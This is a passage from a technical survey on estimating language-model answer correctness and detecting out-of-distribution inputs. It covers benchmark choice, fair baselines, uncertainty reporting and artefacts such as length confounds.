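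An estimator can also do well without reading the answer, by learning that some kinds of question are hard. *Pinocchio* (2026) checks for this in a small external model trained to judge the answers of closed models. The model had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.65 for stated confidence. On 397 test questions that some models got right and others got wrong, it still ranked the right answers above the wrong ones, even though question difficulty was the same for both. By contrast, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses one of its prompts to train a model to predict success from only the question and the name of the model that will answer it.

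With internal access, a confidence estimator can use far fewer numbers than a hidden state contains. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes three vectors at each layer: the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step and the running total that passes to the next layer. It converts each vector into token probabilities with the model's output weights and keeps only the entropy, which gives 84 features for Qwen2.5 7B. Across three models and four datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 for ICR Probe, the strongest earlier method overall. The training and test questions came from the same dataset each time, so these results don't show how well the method works on new kinds of question.

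### When the questions change

Liu, Pan and colleagues checked this by training the white-box estimator on one question-answering dataset and testing it on the other. The last column again shows the best single probability score, chosen after the results were known.

| Target | Test questions | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Best untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
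| Gemma 7B | CoQA | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.881 | 0.773 |
| Llama 2 7B | CoQA | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3 8B | CoQA | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.716 |

The drops range from 0.011 to 0.044. For Gemma and Llama 3, they erase at least half and usually most of the estimator's advantage over an untrained score. The estimator transferred better between groups of MMLU subjects, where it lost at most 0.025, probably because every question has the same multiple-choice format.

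Other estimators perform close to chance on new kinds of answer. *Circe* (2026) tested two earlier classifiers of hidden states, ITI and MIND, on Llama 3 8B's answers to four benchmarks. Their AUROCs were between 0.458 and 0.575. ITI did badly even on TruthfulQA, the source of its training questions. It had been trained on the candidate answers supplied with the dataset, and what it learned did not apply to answers the model wrote.

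Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, found that a classifier trained on hidden states outperformed an untrained score only within its training domain. The untrained score, 1 − Σp², measures how widely each attention head spreads its weights p over the tokens. A head that puts all its weight on one token scores 0, and one that spreads it equally over four tokens scores 0.75. Higher scores, averaged over all heads, tend to accompany wrong answers. The score had an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets.

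These failures occur because an estimator learns how often answers with certain features were right on the training questions, and the same features can go with a very different accuracy on other questions. Suppose an estimator trained on trivia gives 95% confidence whenever all the sampled answers agree, because such answers were right 95% of the time. If users then ask about recently changed tax rules and the target repeats the old ones in every sample, the estimator still gives 95%, although nearly every answer is wrong. Neither more trivia nor a larger classifier would help, because the tax answers have the same features as the trivia answers. Only graded answers about the new rules would reveal the problem, and an operator who had those would already know about it.

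Untrained scores have the same weakness to some extent, because an operator still has to set their threshold on familiar text. A trained estimator also doesn't always fail on unfamiliar questions. The performance of the one by Liu, Pan and colleagues fell only to about that of untrained scores. An operator can compute an OOD score for each new question, using the graded questions as the reference set, and rely on the estimated confidence only when that score is low.

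### Internal features that survive a shift

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict whether open models from three families would answer trivia questions correctly. The classifiers used hidden states from after the models had read a question but before they answered it. The classifiers also predicted correctness on other sets of factual questions, but did much less well on mathematical reasoning.

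Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, propose that some features transfer because the model uses them to solve the task. Many features accompany right answers in the training data, but only some help produce those answers. The ones that do should still be informative when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

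One of their tasks asks the model to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. To solve the task, the model has to represent whether that is the first name or the second. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether it does:

1. Use prompts that the model answers correctly to find the directions in its hidden state that carry this position.
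2. Take a new prompt's values along those directions and insert them into the hidden state of a verified prompt, one the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check whether the output changes accordingly. If the model answered the new prompt with its second name, the verified prompt above should now produce "Tom".
4. Repeat this with several verified prompts. The more often the check succeeds, the higher the confidence.

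If the rows of a matrix Q are the directions from step 1, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the combined hidden state in step 2 is

r = (I − QᵀQ) r_verified + QᵀQ r_new

If a hidden state has two numbers and Q = (1, 0), combining the verified state (0.9, 5) with the new state (−0.8, 2) gives (−0.8, 5). The first number comes from the new prompt's state and the second from the verified state.

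Huang and colleagues tested ten shifts on Llama 3 8B, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight of them. The table shows AUROCs for one shift from each of the five tasks. The ordinary classifier takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token as input, and the confidence column gives the best of four scores based on output probabilities.

| Task and shift | Output confidence | Ordinary classifier, before the shift | Ordinary classifier, after | Counterfactual simulation, after |
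|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range, new currency | 0.631 | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing names, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Questions about Harry Potter, new template | 0.739 | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Results on familiar questions can be misleading. On the price task, the ordinary classifier scored higher than counterfactual simulation before the shift (0.955 to 0.907), but its score fell almost to chance when the prompts used another currency.

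These results are the best evidence that internal access can help on shifted text, but the shifts were mild. Each changed the wording, language or format but not the task. The method also depends on knowing how the model solves the task. On MMLU, where the subjects share only the multiple-choice format, it beat output confidence by just 0.04. Nobody has a description of how a model answers an open-ended request, such as one for advice on a dispute with a landlord. The operator must also edit hidden states as well as read them, and run the model again for each verified prompt.

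### Estimating accuracy for a whole domain

An operator may not need to know which answers are wrong if it is enough to know that the model does badly on, say, pension questions. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, estimate accuracy for each domain from token probabilities. They compute the entropy at each token from the 20 most likely alternatives and summarise each answer with statistics such as the maximum, the mean and several percentiles. They train a classifier on graded answers and average its predictions P over the n answers in a new domain:

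estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ P(answer is right)

A classifier can accurately estimate the model's accuracy on a domain even when it can't tell right from wrong answers within that domain. Suppose it gives every algebra answer 0.8 and every physics answer 0.4, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on algebra and 40% on physics. Both estimates are perfect, although the AUROC within each domain is 0.5. In the experiments, the error of the domain estimates had almost no relation to the AUROC on single answers.

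Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine open models on ten maths and science benchmarks. When they trained the classifier on only GSM8K, which is easy, and OlympiadBench, which is very hard, the estimates for the other eight benchmarks were off by an average of 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini and 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. Training on two sets of medium difficulty gave larger errors, from 9 to 19 points. The choice of training questions mattered far more than the type of classifier. The median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, with one training benchmark, and 6 to 16 points with four. In the best groups of three benchmarks, the model answered 40% to 65% of the questions correctly, presumably because the classifier needs many examples of both successes and failures.

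A simpler method, ATC, did at least as well. It sets a cut-off on one statistic and calculates the share of answers on the better side of it. With maximum entropy as the statistic, ATC's median error over all the training sets was 8 points, compared with 13 for the trained classifier. However, ATC can learn only from right-or-wrong grades, not from scores on a scale.

For ordinary chat, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had GPT-5.4 mini grade the answers from 1 to 10. They divided real users' requests into 11 categories and predicted each category's average score from the other ten. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four of the nine models. For the other five, it was too weak to distinguish from zero, and the study found no explanation for the difference. Success on maths and science did not predict success on chat either. Ministral 3 3B had a correlation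 of 0.98 on maths and science, with the easy and very hard training sets, but −0.22 on chat. Even the good results are imprecise because there are only 11 categories. Gemma 3 4B's correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.94.

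## Choosing test sets and baselines for a fair comparison

An AUROC of 0.95 may be excellent on one test set and poor on another where a simple distance already scores 0.99. A fair comparison of detectors takes five steps:

1. Name the reference set and hold back part of it for testing.
2. Choose OOD texts that resemble the shifts the operator expects in use.
3. Choose baselines, the simple scores that a new method has to beat.
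4. Fix every setting on validation data that does not overlap with the test.
5. Report several metrics, with their uncertainty.

For a banking assistant, the reference set might be 10,000 logged requests that the assistant should answer. The OOD texts should include questions about products the bank doesn't sell and requests meant for other assistants. Film reviews would be a poor choice because people rarely send them to a bank.

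### How the type of shift changes the winner

Arora and colleagues showed in 2021 that the choice of OOD texts can decide which detector looks best. They compared two scores on 14 pairs of datasets, each made up of a reference set and an OOD set. The first score was perplexity under a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on the reference texts. This is a density method, which estimates how probable a text is. The second was the highest class probability from a RoBERTa classifier of nearly the same size, with 110 million parameters.

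Perplexity did better than classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts and worse on both semantic shifts. The table gives AUROCs for six of the dataset pairs. SNLI, MNLI and RTE are sets of sentence pairs for testing inference.

| Shift | Reference set | OOD text | Perplexity | Confidence | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
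| Semantic | Four DBPedia classes | Ten other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
| Background | SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |
| Background | IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | 1.000 |
| Background | SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| Background | MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.967 |

For a text with semantic features s and background features b, the probability of label y is proportional to p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y). The factor p(b | y) is the same for every label, so it cancels. An ideal classifier's predictions therefore don't depend on the background and can't reveal a change in it. Perplexity depends on everything in the text, so other variation can hide a change of topic.

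The evidence is stronger for background shift than for semantic shift, where the result depends on only two pairs. Arora and colleagues made 20 more background-shift pairs from five genres of MNLI, and perplexity beat confidence on all of them, with AUROCs from 0.606 to 0.927 against 0.453 to 0.592. On DBPedia, one of the two semantic-shift pairs, perplexity also did better on the study's version of FPR95, which counts familiar texts wrongly flagged. Model size matters too, since a larger RoBERTa closed the gap on IMDB and Yelp.

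The last column of the table shows scores for a classifier that only counts words and is trained on 80% of the test data. Arora and colleagues used it to estimate the best achievable score. Confidence scored higher on news topics, so the estimate isn't a true upper limit, but it is a simple way to see how hard a test is. A value near 1 means that vocabulary alone separates the two datasets.

Perplexity and confidence both did badly on most of eight further sets of deliberately constructed text. One set consisted of IMDB reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. On this set, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.535 and confidence had 0.637. But the edited reviews are still film reviews, so an operator might reasonably want a detector to accept them.

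### Benchmarks without an overall winner

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) compared eight scores that an operator can add to a trained classifier. They trained RoBERTa five times for each task, with different random seeds. The best scores were nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, which combines the hidden state with the logits. ViM did best on all six semantic shifts between newsgroup topics, with AUROCs of at least 0.973. On the six background shifts between sets of reviews, ViM and nearest-neighbour distance each did best on three.

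Whether the energy score beat maximum softmax probability again depended on the type of shift. It did better on all six semantic shifts and slightly worse on all six background shifts. The test sets also varied widely in difficulty. With news headlines as the reference set, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.996 on text in other languages, 0.801 on headlines about unseen topics and 0.676 on familiar headlines with their words shuffled.

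Baran and colleagues did not include perplexity, so their benchmark doesn't show whether ViM or nearest neighbours would beat it on background shift. Perplexity results from Arora and colleagues aren't directly comparable, because the two studies got different results even for the baseline they share. With SST-2 as the reference set and Yelp as OOD text, maximum softmax probability from RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.575 in one study and 0.757 in the other. Arora and colleagues trained for three epochs, while Baran and colleagues trained for up to 100 and stopped when validation results no longer improved. The 0.182 difference in AUROC is larger than many of the improvements that papers report for new methods, so anyone testing a new detector should rerun the baselines.

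*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares 19 methods on eight datasets. Three take raw text, and the other 16 pair each of eight general-purpose detectors with embeddings from either BERT or OpenAI. No method did best on all eight datasets. LUNAR, a neural network that learns from a text's distances to its neighbours, did best on five when used with OpenAI embeddings. DATE, which trains a transformer to spot replaced words, did best on both spam datasets. ECOD, which looks for extreme values in each dimension of an embedding, did best on film reviews.

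On text-message spam, DATE had an AUROC of 0.940 and LUNAR 0.719, while on Yelp reviews DATE had 0.609 and LUNAR 0.945. Spam contains phone numbers, codes and odd formatting, which a method that looks at individual tokens can catch. The anomalies in the Yelp dataset were negative reviews, which a service that handles restaurant reviews should accept, so a good result on that dataset is weak evidence that a method can catch off-topic requests.

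Much of LUNAR's success came from the embeddings it used. Its AUROC averaged 0.863 over the eight datasets with OpenAI embeddings and 0.688 with BERT embeddings. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) similarly found that embedding quality largely determined the results. With embeddings from large language models, deep detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours. A new detector should therefore be compared with a nearest-neighbour score computed from the same embeddings.

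### Which common test sets still separate methods

CLINC150 is the most useful of the common public sets for testing a digital assistant. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built it from short requests written by paid online workers. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

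It also has 1,200 out-of-scope requests that fit none of the intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Of these, 100 are for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Some were mistakes by workers who were trying to write a request for a known intent. Others came from prompts about topics on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, but only about 69% of the requests written for those prompts were out of scope. Larson and colleagues checked them against the 150 intents, and any operator who collects OOD requests should do the same. They also put all the in-scope requests from one worker into the same split, so that a model couldn't benefit from recognising a worker's style.

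On the CLINC150 test set in 2019, BERT identified the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope requests but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones when it learned "out of scope" as an extra class. Using a threshold on its confidence instead raised out-of-scope recognition to 52.3%. Researchers still use CLINC150 to rank detectors. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) tests its method on CLINC150 and two other sets of short user questions, StackOverflow and Banking77.

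CLINC150 still shows differences among methods that don't use intent labels, such as the gap between BERT and Qwen3-4B in Barkley and colleagues' results. Methods that use labels have less room for improvement on this dataset.

Many older pairs of reference and OOD datasets no longer show which good methods are better. Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. With SST-2 or newsgroup posts as the reference set and text from other tasks as OOD, Mahalanobis and cosine distance had AUROCs of at least 0.990 at every size. Such pairs are useful for finding bugs, because a detector that fails on them probably has one.

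Liu, Zhan and colleagues also used half of the travel intents in CLINC150 as the reference set and the other half as OOD. With cosine distance, AUROC rose from 0.887 for the 7B model to 0.976 for the 65B model, and FPR95 fell from 73.8% to 7.6%, so even this test may soon be too easy for the largest models.

Papers use CLINC150 for several different tests. Some treat the out-of-scope requests as OOD, while others treat some of the 150 intents as OOD. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) notes that two earlier studies on grouping texts dropped the out-of-scope requests and used different versions of the dataset. A paper therefore has to name its version, its OOD texts and any out-of-scope requests it trained on.

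### Grading the OOD texts

A test should contain OOD texts at several distances from the reference set and report a result for each. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, a software library for training text classifiers, define four grades:

- Close: unseen intents from the same broad category as known ones.
- Mid: unseen intents from other categories in the same dataset.
- Far: requests from another dataset.
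- Very far: random letters arranged like words.

The library's classifiers were trained on four sets of user requests, once with out-of-distribution (OOD) examples as an extra class and once without. The table gives their F1 scores for detecting OOD text.

| Dataset | With OOD examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0.362 | 0.433 |
| HWU64 | 0.276 | 0.378 |
| MASSIVE | 0.471 | 0.515 |
| SNIPS | 0.782 | 0.761 |

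Training without OOD examples did better on three of the four, but this is weak evidence against artificial outliers. The version without them appears to use Mahalanobis distance instead of an extra class, so the two versions differ in method as well as training data. That version also used some outliers, because the library sets its threshold using random-letter text, which is one of the grades in the test.

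Arshinov and colleagues combined the grades into a single F1, so readers can't tell which grades the detectors failed on. If a test has equal numbers of mid, far and very far texts, a detector that catches all the very far texts (the gibberish), half of the far ones and none of the mid ones catches 50% overall, but it would be of little use to a bank.

F1 also depends on the proportion of OOD texts in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD texts and wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution ones. On CLINC150's test set, with 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, it makes 900 correct detections and 225 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.85. On a test set with 2,400 in-scope and 60 out-of-scope requests, the same detector makes 54 correct detections and 120 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.46. Arshinov and colleagues included only about as many OOD texts as there are in one large class,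 which may be partly why their F1 scores are so low.

### Baselines for each level of access

A new method should beat the simple scores that anyone with the same access to the model could compute. The table lists a minimum set of these baselines for detecting unfamiliar inputs and another for detecting wrong answers, because the two tasks need different comparisons.

| Access to the target | For unfamiliar inputs | For wrong answers |
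|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance on averaged token vectors | A linear classifier on hidden states |
| Probabilities | Perplexity and entropy, or maximum softmax probability for a classifier | Average token probability and entropy of the answer |
| Answers alone | Nearest-neighbour distance on embeddings from an open model, and a prompted judge | Stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers |

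Anyone with access to the hidden states can also compute the scores in the lower rows, so a white-box method should beat those too. If it can't beat embeddings from an open model, reading the target's hidden states isn't worth the trouble. Hofmann and colleagues point out that many scores designed for trained models assume a classifier, so they don't carry over directly to a model that writes summaries.

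A black-box method should be compared with other black-box methods, because those are the alternatives for an operator who sees only a model's answers. Neither losing to a white-box score nor beating a weak one shows whether the method is a good choice for that operator. A separate comparison with a strong white-box method shows how much access to the model's internals would improve detection, which helps an operator decide whether to switch to an open-weight model.

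No published study appears to have compared all three levels of access on the same OOD texts. Liu, Pan and colleagues tested all three, but to predict which answers were wrong. Other studies cover two levels, and their comparisons aren't entirely fair. For example, Liu, Zhan and colleagues compared hidden-state distances with the probabilities of class names, and the distances worked much better. But their prompt to the models without fine-tuning named neither the task nor the classes, so little in it made a class name a likely output.

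*ELOQ* (2024) compares hidden states with models' answers as ways to detect questions that a supplied document can't answer. A classifier built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was about as accurate as asking the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 directly, but the classifier was trained on labelled examples, while the larger model received only a prompt.

### What else has to be equal

Access is only one of the differences that can decide a comparison. Five others need to be equal, or the paper should show how much they matter:

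- Reference data. In one test by Liu, Zhan and colleagues with a single training example per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, while cosine distance had 0.954. A covariance matrix needs far more texts than that.
- Outliers. These include real OOD texts, artificial ones and descriptions of the OOD category in a prompt. Outliers used only to choose settings count as well.
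- Labels. A method that knows the intent of each reference text should face others that know it too.
- Model size. A new score computed from a 7-billion-parameter model can beat an old score computed from BERT just because the model is better.
- Calls. Generating 20 answers takes far more computation than reading a prompt once, so a paper should report time or cost along with the number of calls.

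In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) show how much a description of the outliers can help. They asked GPT-4o to score texts from five of the NLP-ADBench datasets, using one prompt that named only the normal categories and another that also named the anomalous one. The table compares the AUROCs with those of the best detector trained on normal texts, chosen separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Best trained detector | GPT-4o, normal categories only | GPT-4o, both |
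|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.923 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| BBC News | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| IMDB | 0.737 | 0.935 | 0.967 |
| N24News | 0.832 | 0.767 | 0.990 |
| SMS spam | 0.940 | 0.794 | 0.986 |

GPT-4o performed best on two of the five datasets when the prompt named only the normal categories, and on all five when it also named the anomalous one. When the prompt asks for "food" articles or "spam", GPT-4o is classifying texts into known categories, so the fair baseline is a classifier trained on examples of both normal and anomalous texts. Naming only the normal categories is closer to OOD detection.

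### An invented comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A paper presents a black-box detector for a banking assistant. The detector samples 20 answers to each request, measures how they differ, and passes the results to a classifier trained on 1,000 banking requests and 1,000 artificial outliers. Its AUROC is 0.91. The only baseline is a white-box score, Mahalanobis distance on hidden states, which processes each request once, is fitted without outliers, and has an AUROC of 0.88. The paper concludes that internal access is unnecessary.

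| Conditions | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 20 calls each | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| One call each | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| No outliers for either | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Outliers for both | 0.91 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the white-box score is an average over 20 paraphrases, because measuring the distance 20 times on the same text would give the same number each time. Averaging hardly helps, and the black-box method still wins. When each method gets only one call, the black-box method has no other answers to compare and loses clearly. It also loses when neither method trains on outliers, and when both do and the white-box method becomes a linear classifier on hidden states. The published result therefore depended on both the black-box method's extra calls and its extra training data.

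An operator without internal access can't use the white-box detector, so the black-box one might still be the best available. But if a small classifier on open embeddings, trained on the same 2,000 texts, scores 0.92 without calling the target model, the black-box detector's 20 calls per request are wasted. With the same training data, lacking internal access then lowers the score by 0.03, from 0.95 to 0.92.

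### Fixing the settings and reporting uncertainty

Baran and colleagues and Li, Li and colleagues used each method's recommended settings, which favours methods whose defaults happen to suit text. In NLP-ADBench, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.468 on AG News with OpenAI embeddings and 0.667 with BERT's, perhaps because the default settings don't suit OpenAI's larger vectors. It is fairer to tune every method with the same number of trials on the same validation texts. The validation outliers should differ in kind from the test outliers, as should any artificial outliers used for training.

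*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) predicts which answers from a clinical language model users will reject. It follows a good order of work, choosing its predictor on validation data and then testing it on 19 weeks of later use. The AUROC was 0.719, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.670 to 0.767.

That interval comes from bootstrapping, which takes three steps:

1. Draw as many texts from the test set as it contains, putting each one back before the next draw.
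2. Compute AUROC on the drawn texts.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

To compare two detectors, the researcher should compute both AUROCs on each draw of test texts and record the difference. The same hard texts often lower both scores, so the detectors' separate intervals can overlap even when one detector is reliably better. If the interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.04, the better detector's lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of test texts.

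Bootstrapping doesn't measure variation between training runs. With computer newsgroups as the reference set and politics as OOD, the AUROC of DICE, one of the weaker methods tested by Baran and colleagues, had a standard deviation of 0.132 over five runs, compared with 0.005 for nearest neighbours. NLP-ADBench reports some results twice, in its main comparison and in a later test of smaller embeddings, and the AUROCs for the same method differ by up to 0.036. A new method that leads by 0.01 after a single run may have no real advantage.

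Researchers should report AUROC alongside FPR95 and the share of OOD texts caught at a false-alarm rate acceptable for the service. This last metric needs a large test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, but leaves the entry blank for test sets with fewer than 100 negative examples. With 50 in-distribution texts, one false alarm is already a 2% rate. Researchers should also report each metric separately for each kind of shift, because an average over easy and hard shifts mostly reflects how many of each they included.

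## Checking that a good result is not an artefact

A detector can beat fair baselines by a clear margin and still measure the wrong thing. It may score spam highly only because spam messages are longer than ordinary ones. Its score may be reversed on some kinds of text, so the least familiar texts look the most familiar. The test may also be faulty if texts labelled OOD are in the reference data.

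### Matching the lengths

OOD test texts are often much longer or shorter than the reference texts. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested detectors on text-message spam and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. The spam averaged 2.34 times as many tokens as ordinary messages, and the jailbreaks averaged 3.27 times as many as harmless prompts.

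One of the detectors was adapted from D²HScore, a hidden-state score designed to check generated answers. Its AUROCs were 0.919 on Spam and 0.836 on Jailbreak. When Saghir compared only texts of similar length, these fell to 0.530 and 0.455, no better than guessing.

Matching lengths takes four steps:

1. Pool the in-distribution and OOD test texts and sort them by number of tokens.
2. Cut the sorted list into about ten bins of roughly equal size.
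3. In each bin, randomly drop texts from the larger group until both groups have the same number. Skip any bin that contains only one group.
4. Combine the remaining texts, compute AUROC, and average the result over several random draws.

Suppose a test has 60 in-distribution texts and 60 OOD texts, sorted into three bins by length. The short bin has 38 in-distribution texts and 2 OOD ones, the middle bin has 20 of each, and the long bin has 2 in-distribution texts and 38 OOD ones. A useless detector that outputs the bin number as its score has an AUROC of 0.90. Matching on length keeps 2 texts of each kind in the short bin, 20 in the middle bin and 2 in the long bin, and the AUROC drops to 0.50.

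Matching leaves only 48 of the 120 texts. In Saghir's main analysis, it kept 91% of the valid inputs on HateSpeech, a set of tweets, but only 43% on Jailbreak and 30% on Spam, which left 59 messages of each kind. The matched result applies only to lengths at which both kinds of text occur. Small differences in length also remain within each bin, though varying the number of bins from 5 to 20 changed Saghir's AUROCs by at most 0.021.

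Matching prompts by length can also raise a score. Trajectory radius is a Mahalanobis distance on nine numbers that describe how hidden states change across layers. On Jailbreak, matching raised its AUROC from 0.765 to 0.850. Length may have been hiding part of the signal, or the remaining prompts may have been easier. The 0.850 is also biased upward because Saghir used those prompts to choose the nine numbers. On held-out prompts, the matched AUROC was 0.657, with only 18 prompts of each kind and a 95% interval from 0.488 to 0.853. The harmless prompts and the jailbreaks also came from different collections, and matching lengths can't remove their other differences.

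An operator whose unwanted messages really are longer can reasonably use length to detect them, but counting tokens doesn't require a language model. A table of results should therefore include a length-only baseline, and the result on length-matched texts shows what the detector adds beyond length.

Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.960 for raw likelihood on text-message spam, but part of that result may be due to message length, which affects raw likelihood. In Saghir's length-matched test, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.298, so it tended to rank spam as more familiar than ordinary messages. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on ordinary messages and Saghir had not.

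### Length when the target is a wrong answer

Length can also distort the evaluation of scores that predict wrong answers, because the grading can depend on it too. Suppose a grader marks every answer over 100 tokens as wrong. Any score that rises with length will then seem good at finding wrong answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves that random grading errors make AUROC noisy without favouring any method. When grading errors depend on the same thing as the score, such as length, they favour some methods, and collecting more data doesn't remove that bias.

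*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. It graded Mistral 7B's answers to Google search questions by word overlap with a reference answer, counting scores below 0.3 as wrong. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for detecting wrong answers, but 0.584 when the grader was a language model, whose grades agreed much better with people's. Answers over 100 tokens consistently fell below the cut-off, whether right or wrong. Liu, Pan and colleagues and Pedapati and colleagues also graded short answers by word overlap, so the AUROCs of their confidence estimators may have the same problem.

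Length can still be informative with a better grader. Santilli and colleagues found that length-only baselines ranked last when language models did the grading. But in *The Illusion of Progress*, which also used a language model as grader, the average length of ten sampled answers from Mistral had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. Long answers can be a real sign of error, especially in maths, where harder problems need longer solutions.

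Instead of matching texts, one can estimate how a score depends on length and subtract that part. This keeps every text but relies on a good estimate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) did this for a count of hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", in Qwen3-8B's answers to maths problems. The count's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after the correction, so the hedging words contributed nothing beyond length.

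### Why a distance score can rank texts backward

A score can rank texts in the wrong order even when their lengths are equal. The hateful and ordinary tweets in HateSpeech had the same average length even before matching. On held-out tweets, a linear classifier trained with labels had an AUROC of 0.644, while trajectory radius, which used the same nine features without labels, had 0.444. The features therefore contain information about hate speech, but distance from the reference mean ranks hateful tweets as slightly more familiar than ordinary ones.

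This can happen because a group's average squared distance has two parts. If μ is the reference mean and ν is the mean of the group being scored, then

average of ‖z − μ‖² = ‖ν − μ‖² + average of ‖z − ν‖²

The first part is how far the group's centre lies from the reference mean, and the second is the group's spread around its own centre. To derive this, write z − μ as (z − ν) + (ν − μ) and square it. The cross term, 2(z − ν)ᵀ(ν − μ), averages to zero because z − ν does. For Mahalanobis distance, where C is the group's covariance, the same steps give

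average of d² = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + trace(Σ⁻¹C)

Suppose there is one feature, on which the reference texts have mean 0 and variance 4, and the OOD texts have mean 1 and variance 1. The average squared distance from the reference mean is 0² + 4 = 4 for the reference texts and 1² + 1 = 2 for the OOD texts, so the OOD texts look more familiar even though their mean is different. If both groups are Gaussian, the distance score has an AUROC of about 0.41, while a classifier that has learned from labels that OOD texts tend to have higher values gets about 0.67.

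The next table gives the difference between the OOD and in-distribution groups on Saghir's held-out, length-matched texts. ToxicChat contains user requests to a chatbot, and the toxic ones are treated as OOD. A negative total means the OOD texts are closer to the reference mean on average.

| Test set | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC of trajectory radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateSpeech | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
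| ToxicChat | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| Jailbreak | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

The OOD centre is further away in all four sets, but on HateSpeech and ToxicChat the smaller spread outweighs this. The evidence is weaker for ToxicChat, whose 95% interval runs from 0.374 to 0.540.

Saghir tested the explanation by rescaling each OOD group around its own centre until its spread matched that of the in-distribution texts. AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech and fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on Spam, where the extra spread had been helping. This supports the explanation, but the rescaling isn't a usable fix because it requires knowing which texts are OOD. The formula can also disagree with AUROC, because it describes averages while AUROC depends on how individual texts are ranked.

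Nobody has established why hateful tweets vary less on these features. Perhaps ordinary tweets cover many subjects while hateful ones return to a few. In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a related difference in text embeddings. Spam formed compact clusters away from normal messages, but hate speech was scattered among normal texts. Detectors rarely reached an AUROC above 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language.

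### Why reversing the sign is not a remedy

Reversing a score's sign turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so HateSpeech's 0.444 would become 0.556. But a researcher who uses the test labels to find every AUROC below 0.5, then reverses those scores, will never report an AUROC below 0.5. A detector that outputs random numbers might get 0.46 on one test set and 0.53 on another, and the researcher would report 0.54 and 0.53.

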